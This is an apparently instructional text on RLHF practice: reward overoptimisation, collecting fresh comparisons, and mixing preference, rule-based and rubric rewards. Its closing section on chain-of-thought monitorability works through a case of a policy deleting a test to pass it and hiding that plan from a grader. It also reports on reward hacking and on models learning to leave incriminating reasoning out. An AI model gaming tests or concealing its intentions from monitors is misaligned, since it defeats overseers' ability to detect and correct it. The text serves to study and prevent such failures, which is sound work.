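| The score rises but people's preference for the policy stalls or falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the copy that people liked best, and improve the reward model before continuing |
| Words run together, or other malformed text appears | The policy is far outside the reward model's training data | Stop the run, go back to an earlier copy and tighten the KL limit |
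| KL divergence climbs quickly while the score hardly moves | Updates are too large, or the drift has nothing to do with the reward | Lower the learning rate, and check that the software computes probabilities correctly |
| Responses grow steadily longer | The reward model overrates length | Compare responses of equal length, score padded rewrites, and correct the reward if they score higher |
| An apology, stock phrase or format spreads through the responses | The reward model overrates that feature | Score the same responses with and without it, and add comparisons that differ only in that respect |
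| The gradient suddenly grows | The policy may have found a sharp peak in the reward | Read the highest-scoring responses, and try gradient regularisation if they are bad |
| Reward models in an ensemble disagree more than they did at the start | The responses are unfamiliar to the reward models | Have people label the responses with the most disagreement |
| A bounded reward is close to its maximum for most prompts | The reward no longer separates good responses from better ones | Stop, or use stronger reference responses |
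| Users approve of the model but expert testers are uneasy | The user test may share a bias with the reward | Delay the release and design a test for the behaviour that worries the experts |

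## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Most of the methods in the previous section limit the damage a reward model's errors can do. To correct the errors, developers usually need people to compare responses from the current policy.

### Why a reward model goes stale

The reward model stays fixed during a PPO run while the text it scores keeps changing. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a result from Bai's team that the average ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during training. The policy was now typically writing text that the starting model would almost never have written, and nobody had compared any of it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model becomes much worse at telling better responses from worse ones after such a shift.

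The reward model can also become less accurate as the policy improves, because the first comparisons come from a weak model and include few pairs in which both responses are good. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward models only on pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happens because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and their scores are close together. New comparisons mainly help with the shortage of good responses in the training data.

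The same team found a way to detect the problem without new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Such a gap can signal that it's time to collect new comparisons. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the reward models are still accurate, because two models trained on the same labellers' choices can make the same mistakes.

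### How a refresh works

Each round normally covers thousands of comparisons, because updating a language model after every single one would cost too much. A round has six steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy, on new prompts as well as old ones.
2. Choose which responses to pair.
3. Have people label the pairs, and include some pairs from earlier rounds to check that the labellers' standards haven't changed.
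4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
5. Test it on held-out comparisons from every round, and report each round separately.
6. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, or start again from the supervised model.

Sampling only from the latest policy is risky because reinforcement learning makes a policy's output less varied, and a comparison can't show whether labellers like a feature that all the responses share. Bai's team served several versions of the policy to their labellers at once. Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two responses from the current policy next to two from the original model. They used these labels to measure progress and could also train on them.

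Teams keep old comparisons in the training data so that the reward model can still identify ordinary bad text. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in its training data through every round of work on Llama 2. But old data can outweigh the new. If a team adds 10,000 comparisons to 90,000 old ones, the new ones make up 10% of the data, and counting each of them three times raises their share to 25%. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 labels to give new ones enough weight.

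A retrained reward model also has a new zero point and scale. If its scores average 2 points higher than before, a value function carried over from the previous round will underestimate nearly every response, so almost all tokens will look better than they are. Ziegler's team avoided this by rescaling each new reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's responses.

Teams handle the last step differently. Christiano's and Ziegler's teams kept training the same policy, while Bai's team trained a new one each time. Starting again requires a full training run, but it discards behaviors the policy learned from the old reward model's errors. Continuing takes less compute and is probably safe if people still prefer the current policy to the starting model.

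### The early experiments

Christiano's team tested the value of collecting labels throughout training by instead collecting them all at the start. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The learned reward then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The simulated judge always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the failure came from labels that covered the wrong situations rather than from labelling mistakes.

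Ziegler's team compared language model policies trained with human labels gathered throughout the run to policies trained with the same number of labels on the original model's text. For the online runs, the team collected some labels before training and planned to collect three-quarters of the rest in the first half of the run. The table shows how often people preferred the online policy.

| Task | Labels | Preferred the online policy |
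|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference to style, which the model could learn from very little data. Each summarisation result is based on 1,024 articles but compares only one pair of training runs. In the same set of tests, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts. More labels should not make a policy worse, so the difference between runs is probably large. The paper also gives an inconsistent figure for Reddit posts, 71%, in its introduction, and according to a footnote the advantage in ROUGE scores may be largely noise. OpenAI made a stronger claim when it announced the work, saying that summarisation needed online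 data collection.

Collecting labels continuously also caused practical problems. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's choices. Ziegler's team failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences, which they blamed partly on the difficulty of quality control. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

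Bai's team worked in this way, with roughly weekly updates over about five weeks. They collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 67% |

People clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sources to one trained without the last source. That test was unfair because the preferred policy also had about 20% more data and improved settings, so the team trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each source. People preferred the policy trained on all three sources.

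This is the best early evidence for refreshing the data, because people judged the results and the amount of data was equal. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the RLHF policies' responses, since a third of the mixture was best-of-$n$ samples. The test also covered only helpfulness, with one run of each kind.

New comparisons of the same kind may not be enough, as work on harmlessness shows. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Labellers had been choosing the *more harmful* of two responses, which let them explore how the model could go wrong. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful refusal looks like. The policy's scores on harmful requests had already reached the top of the range in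 the data. Bai's team concluded that labellers should choose the best response in future.

### Later projects with many rounds

Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators called a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better or unsure" as the models improved. A team learns much less from such labels about which response is better. If the true gap between two responses is 1 point, people choose the better one 73% of the time, and it takes about 15 judgements to distinguish that rate from an even split by two standard errors. At a gap of 0.2 points, they choose it 55% of the time, and the same test takes about 400 judgements.

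However, the fourteen rounds don't isolate the effect of repeatedly collecting new comparisons. Later batches also had more annotators, more experienced annotators and longer conversations, any of which could have contributed to the models' progress.

The same difficulty affects a more recent project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which developed 15 generations of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. For each generation, the team gathered new conversations and labels, trained new reward models and updated the chat model. In seven-day tests on users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Each generation combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on new data, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward model alone. The goal was also engagement, which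 a model can raise without giving better answers, as the GPT-4o episode suggests.

### Which pairs to label

The simplest choice is to sample random pairs of responses from the current policy, which trains the reward model on the kind of responses it will have to score. Every round needs some random pairs for testing anyway, because accuracy on specially chosen pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

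Another option is to label pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Suppose three reward models give the first response in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. A label would show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give it 50%, their predictions agree, and a label would probably improve them little. Christiano's team drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and labelled those on which their three reward models disagreed most.

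"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most gave worse results on some tasks than choosing at random. The paper describes this method as a crude approximation to choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in a label. A strange pair can cause a lot of disagreement even though labeling it is useless, because the policy will never produce anything like it. Selecting only the most disputed tenth of pairs also trains the reward model on an unrepresentative sample of the policy's text. A cautious team can choose half of the pairs by disagreement and half at random, then check which half improves the reward model's accuracy more on a random test set.

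Neither method changes what the policy writes, so neither can collect labels on good kinds of response that the policy rarely produces. This is the problem of exploration and exploitation, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* as a balance between gathering new information about the environment and using current knowledge to earn more reward.

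#### Value-incentivised exploration

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), encourage exploration by changing how the reward is fitted. Let $L(r)$ be the usual loss summed over the comparisons collected so far, and let $J^*(r)$ be the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could earn if $r$ were correct. VPO chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{L(r)-\alpha J^*(r)\big\}$$

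The second term favours reward functions under which some policy could do very well, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Because adding a constant to every reward would raise $J^*$ without changing the loss, VPO also requires the average reward under a fixed *calibration policy* to be zero.

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers to a prompt include a worked example, and no labeller has compared one yet. Two reward functions fit the data equally well. One scores answers with an example 1 point higher than the rest, and the other scores them 1 point lower. With a KL coefficient of 0.2 and the starting model as the calibration policy, $J^*$ is 0.17 for the first function and 0.01 for the second. VPO therefore selects the first, and the best policy under it includes an example 60% of the time. Labellers then see many examples, and if they dislike them, the next fit of the reward model corrects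 the mistake. Under the second function, the best policy would include an example about once in 15,000 answers, so the team might never find out whether people like them.

VPO does not need a separate reward model. It can use the DPO loss with an extra term that lowers the probability of the calibration policy's typical responses. This term adds optimism about unfamiliar responses and is meant for collecting data. When no more labels will be collected, VPO reverses the term's sign and becomes pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, much like the cautious ensembles described earlier.

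In a simple test with ten possible responses and five comparisons per step, VPO with a well-chosen $\alpha$ lost less reward in the long run than a method without the extra term, but slightly more over the first 100 steps. Mei's team reports better results on Reddit summaries too. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall roughly halves when $T$ quadruples. This guarantee is little help in estimating how many labels a real project needs, because the bound includes a factor of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward's weights. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that factor is about 3.6 billion.

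More recent work uses other methods to improve label efficiency. Nie's team removes near-duplicate prompts, limits any one character to 3% of the conversations, and filters pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model doesn't learn to favor these features instead of quality. Asghari's work on efficient exploration used a simulated judge, which answers immediately and applies the same standard in every round, so any reduction in labels still needs to be confirmed with human judges.

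### When a fixed model supplies the new labels

Some methods called online or iterative RLHF collect no new human labels. Dong's team wanted a recipe that open-source projects could afford, so they trained a model on public preference datasets to replace the labellers. Each round works like online DPO, except that this model, which stays fixed, chooses between the policy's new responses. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) trains no reward model and uses an existing language model to choose.

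These rounds can correct the *policy*, because it gets feedback on its current mistakes and can learn what the stand-in has already learned from its training data. Dong's explanation is close to Swamy's argument that judging is easier to learn than writing. Dong's team also cites a project in which a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters gave useful guidance over several rounds.

More rounds can't correct the judge. If it scores padded answers higher, it will still do so in the fourth round, and 40,000 more of its labels will only train the policy to pad more consistently. The judge probably also becomes less useful as the policy improves, because a better policy produces more pairs that are hard to judge. Dong's team tested two kinds of judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model. They were right on 99.4% and 98.3% of the ordinary chat comparisons in RewardBench, but on only 65.1% and 65.8%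 of the hard chat comparisons. Teams that use a fixed judge can have people label a few hundred random pairs in each round, and stop when the judge's labels match theirs little more often than chance.

### One round of labels or four

Suppose a team can pay for 40,000 comparisons. Its labellers complete 10,000 a week, and the team needs another week to retrain and test the reward model and train a policy. The team could collect all the labels in one round, or collect them in four rounds and wait for a new policy between rounds. It could also keep labellers comparing responses from the latest finished policy while the next one trains.

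| Plan | Total time | Policy runs | Comparisons of trained policies' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 5 weeks | 1 | 0 |
| Four rounds, waiting each time | 8 weeks | 4 | 30,000 |
| Four rounds, overlapping | 5 weeks | 4 | 20,000 |

The overlapping plan takes no longer than a single round, but the labellers spend the second week on the starting model's text because no trained policy is ready yet.

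Extra policy runs can expose faults that are rare in the starting model's responses. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 of those responses, but the reward model overrates it, and after the first policy run it appears in 30% of responses. If all 40,000 comparisons use random pairs from the starting model, about 8 will contain the fault in exactly one response, too few to make much difference. With four rounds of 10,000, the first round contains about 2 such pairs, but the second, which uses the trained policy's responses, contains about 4,200. If people dislike the fault, the next reward model will almost certainly learn that.

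Splitting the budget weakens the first reward model, which has a quarter of the data, but the loss may be small. The two formulas that best fitted Aouad's experiments with best-of-$n$ sampling imply that 10,000 comparisons give 7% or 13% less improvement than 40,000. Those experiments used a gold reward model in place of people, so this is only a rough guide.

Two rounds of 20,000 comparisons are a reasonable compromise. They take six weeks and two policy runs, and the second round would contain about 8,400 comparisons that expose the fault. A third or fourth round is worthwhile if the policy develops a new fault after the first is corrected. A team can check for this by reading samples after the second run. For a narrow change of style, Ziegler's results suggest that one round is enough.

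A team can also test its schedule with simulated labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a setup the team could use, where a gold reward model labels the comparisons and is much larger than the reward models being trained. The team can then compare restarting the policy with continuing to train it, or two rounds of collection with four. The test won't show how tired human labellers get, or how their standards change once most of the responses they see are good.

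## Combining the preference score with other reward signals

New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors, but some prompts have a better source of reward. A *verifiable reward* comes from a check with a definite result, such as comparing a number with a known answer or running code against unit tests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, treats the term as another name for rule-based rewards, which also include rewards for following fixed format rules. When no program can check a response, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model apply it.

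### Three prompts and the rewards that suit them

If a prompt asks for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, a program can check the response by comparing its final answer with 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with checks like this, and required final answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that the program could find them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the team used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. A preference model would have to work out the sum itself, and it might score a clear explanation that ends in 410 above a terse correct one.

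An exact check can also be wrong, because it may reject a correct answer written as "four hundred" and it gives full marks to a lucky guess. When a correct answer can take many forms, DeepSeek uses a model to decide whether the response matches a reference answer, according to the earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That model can make mistakes too, but comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem. A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the policy learned from the check. *Sailing by the Stars* cites research in which random and incorrect rewards worked like correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, so a run with random rewards is a useful control.

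A learned preference score is the best main signal for training a model to write condolence letters, which have no single correct answer. People can compare two letters fairly easily, but few could write down everything that makes one better. A rubric can help with particular points, such as whether the letter gets the dead person's name right or invents shared memories, but a rubric used alone could give full marks to a letter that meets every criterion and reads like a form letter. A fixed rule can check simple requirements, such as a user's limit of 150 words.

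Suppose a landlord asks for an advertisement for a flat, worded to discourage people of a certain religion from applying. A good response would contain the advertisement without the discriminatory wording, and a note that this wording was left out. Preference data is unreliable for such cases because datasets such as LMArena and HH-RLHF contradict each other on refusals. A fixed rule that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would treat a partial refusal like a complete one. A rubric can give separate marks for a usable advertisement and for the absence of discriminatory wording. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, but other people can read the rubric and challenge those decisions.

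### Adding scores on different scales

The simplest way to combine two reward signals is a weighted sum, but this works badly if their scales differ. Suppose a preference model and a ten-point rubric score three condolence letters. Letter A is eloquent but full of invented memories, letter B is plainer and accurate, and letter C is accurate but cold.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
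| Preference score | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of the rubric's criteria met | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Plain sum** | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Preference score, standardised | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Rubric score, standardised | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| **Sum of standardised scores** | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |

The plain sum ranks the letters in the same order as the preference score. Two letters' rubric scores can differ by at most 1, so the rubric can't change their order if their preference scores are more than 1 point apart. The developers standardise the scores by subtracting each signal's mean for the prompt and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 1.63 for the preference scores and 0.24 for the rubric scores. Both signals then have equal influence, and letter B comes first.

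GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but this doesn't solve the problem. It standardises the combined reward after the developers add the scores, so letter A would still come first.

Standardising within each prompt can also exaggerate small differences. If the three letters met 89%, 90% and 91% of a longer rubric's criteria, standardising would make those differences count as much as the gap between 30% and 90%. It is safer to divide each score by a constant. The developers can measure how much each score typically varies between the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and use that figure for the whole run. With a constant of 0.24, the scores of 89% and 91% would be only 0.08 apart. Calculating the constant from scores pooled across all prompts would make it too large, because the preference model's per-prompt offsets would add to the measured spread.

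After standardising the signals, the developers still have to choose how much weight to give each one, for instance by training short runs with several settings and having people compare the results.

### Letting one score override another

A sum also lets a high score on one measure make up for a failure on another. For example, three responses to the landlord might each get a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1.

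| | Writes the discriminatory advertisement | Writes a fair one and declines the rest | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Safety | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Plain sum | 3.05 | 2.40 | −0.02 |
| Safety score only | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gate | −3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The discriminatory advertisement has the higher sum. Giving safety a weight of 2 would put the fair one first, but the policy keeps changing. If it later writes a discriminatory advertisement that scores 8 for helpfulness, the weight would have to be about 7.7 to keep the fair one first.

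The gate in the last row gives a fixed −3 to any response with a safety score below 0.15 and otherwise uses the helpfulness score, so helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below the threshold. However, the reward jumps at the threshold. Two responses with safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16 may be equally safe, but if both score 1.5 for helpfulness, their rewards differ by 4.5 points. And if every response to a prompt falls below the threshold, they all get the same reward, and the policy can't learn which was least bad.

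For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with a gate to choose between their scores. The reward was the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Unsafe responses therefore got different rewards depending on how unsafe they were, so the policy could learn to be safer. The team then whitened the resulting score to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

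If the team had tagged the landlord's prompt as risky, only the safety score would count, and the complete refusal would earn the highest reward. A gate that uses the helpfulness score whenever a response is safe enough handles such mixed requests better, as long as the safety model can distinguish a partial refusal from full compliance.

### Separate prompts and separate stages

Developers can also avoid combining scores by giving each prompt a single kind of reward. DeepSeek did this in the last stage of training R1. Maths, coding and logic prompts got rule-based rewards, while general prompts were split between a helpfulness dataset and a safety dataset, each with its own reward model. This makes it harder for a pleasant style to compensate for a wrong answer in mathematics. But a prompt like the landlord's has to go into one dataset, so either the useful half of the response or the refusal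 isn't directly rewarded.

Scale still matters when the reward signals apply to different prompts, because they all update the same weights. If half the answers to a maths problem are right, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5. Preference scores for a letter might have a standard deviation of 2. With RLOO, the letter would then affect the policy update about four times as strongly as the maths problem. GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards.

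The same division can exaggerate a minor reward. DeepSeek's model had been mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a bonus equal to the share of words there that were in the target language. Suppose all 16 responses to a maths problem are correct, and the bonus is 1.00 for half of them and 0.96 for the other half. GRPO gives the two halves advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right, half were wrong and all had the same bonus. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus kept the language consistent and hardly affected the maths score, but slightly lowered the coding score.

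Using the signals in different training stages separates them further. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, all rewards came from rules. The second stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. In an example run it published, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. A team can watch for this kind of damage without new human labels by regularly testing the policy on problems with known answers.

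*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, suggests that the order of the stages matters too, and that preference rewards become feasible only after earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. This is plausible, though the harm in DeepSeek's example came from too much preference training, not from starting it too early. A later stage can also undo what an earlier one taught, as when RLHF made Nemotron-Cascade worse at following exact instructions. Developers therefore need to rerun the earlier stages' tests after each new stage.

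### Where preference rewards remain in current training

To test how well a model could do without preference rewards, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added preference rewards to R1 largely to fix such weaknesses.

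Responses scored by a preference model made up a small part of the training. If the last stage used batches of 512 responses, as the first did, its final 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, and many of those answered reasoning problems and were scored by rules. By comparison, InstructGPT's policy trained on 256,000 responses, all scored by a preference model.

Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a training sequence similar to R1's, which ends by combining verifiable rewards with scores from preference reward models.

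| Model or recipe | Where the preference reward comes in | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Questions without a definite answer, such as creative writing | Rules for mathematics and code |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage | Rules for reasoning, format and language; a safety model |
| Nemotron-Cascade (2025) and Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | One of several reinforcement learning stages | Separate stages for other abilities |
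| GPT-4o update (2025) | A primary reward signal combined with users' ratings | Several signals, with undisclosed weights |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes reinforcement learning that taught the models to think before answering, but it doesn't specify what the reward consisted of. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much human preferences influenced these models. The open recipes are good evidence that preference rewards are still in use, but weaker evidence of how companies that publish less train their models.

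### Labels from people and labels from a model

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had a scalar output like InstructGPT's, but it learned from another language model's preferences. Its training labels were 66,000 judgments by DeepSeek-V3 on pairs of responses. The reward model therefore predicts what DeepSeek-V3 would choose, and it predicts human choices only to the extent that DeepSeek-V3 agrees with people. Calling this process "learning from human feedback" would be misleading.

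DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order because language models can favour whichever comes first. The team averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset. These steps reduce random errors and the biases from order and length, but they can't remove a bias that affects all four verdicts, such as one toward DeepSeek-V3's own style. Dropping the close pairs also gives the reward model fewer examples of the fine distinctions it will have to make late in training.

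Using a model instead of people to label pairs most clearly reduces cost, since a model can label millions of pairs that people would never have time to read. The effect on quality is harder to establish. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices would probably learn GPT-4's preference for its own responses. Policies can also learn to mislead the model that supplied the labels, as happened with gpt-oss-120b. Evaluating the finished policy with the same model or a similar one would then make the results look better than they are.

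Policies also exploit reward models trained on human choices, so DeepSeek's reward hacking doesn't show that its AI labels were at fault. A fair test would be to have people and a language model label the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, train a policy against each reward model, and have people compare the two policies. DeepSeek published no such test for R1. A team that can't afford one can still have people label a few hundred of the pairs and look at where they disagree with the language model's labels. Disagreements concentrated on, say, long letters will push the policy in a particular direction, while those spread evenly over all kinds of prompt are mostly noise.

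### What the scorer sees when a model reasons first

Developers of a reasoning model have to decide whether the reward model, or any other automated grader, scores the chain of thought as well as the final answer. DeepSeek had its helpfulness model score only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It had its safety model score the whole response, to detect harmful content in the reasoning too.

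If the preference score leaves out the reasoning, wasteful or repetitive reasoning goes unpenalized unless a separate rule limits its length. If users can read the reasoning, harmful text there is also a problem in itself.

The main argument for leaving the model's reasoning ungraded is that this keeps it useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful behaviour, so that developers can block or review the response. The reasoning can show an intention to misbehave that doesn't appear in the final answer, because training has rewarded answers that don't display it. If a grader also penalises bad intentions in the reasoning, the policy may learn to stop writing them down.

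Suppose a policy has to fix a program so that it passes a test. An honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and deleting the test always works. A passed test earns 1 point, and a grader that reads the policy's reasoning subtracts 2 points if the policy writes that it will delete the test.

| Behaviour | Average reward if the grader reads only the result | Average reward if it also reads the reasoning |
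|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends on the policy's reasoning as well as the result, the policy gets the most reward by cheating without revealing the plan in its reasoning. When only the result is scored, cheating still increases the reward but hiding the plan does not, so a monitor is more likely to find it. The developers can then remove the incentive to cheat by penalising the deletion of the test.

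In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and offers initial guidelines for what it should contain. One guideline is headed "Prevent training on chain-of-thought", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Under this guideline, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI wants graders tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, which fits the approach of penalising the cheating itself rather than the plan to cheat. OpenAI describes the guidelines as its current thinking and expects to revise them, so they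 don't show that every run already complies.

Companies have broken this rule by accident. In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders were given transcripts that included the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and found no clear damage to monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It was more critical of Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. One easy safeguard is to put a distinctive string into the reasoning of a few test responses and check that it never appears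 in a grader's input.

Training still affects the reasoning when it is hidden from graders. With GRPO or RLOO, every token of a response shares the same advantage, so rewarding a good final answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely. How much this harms monitoring is unclear. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, and that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer.

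OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less reassuring. It measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control, which could make it easier for a model to leave out something incriminating. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models become more capable. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
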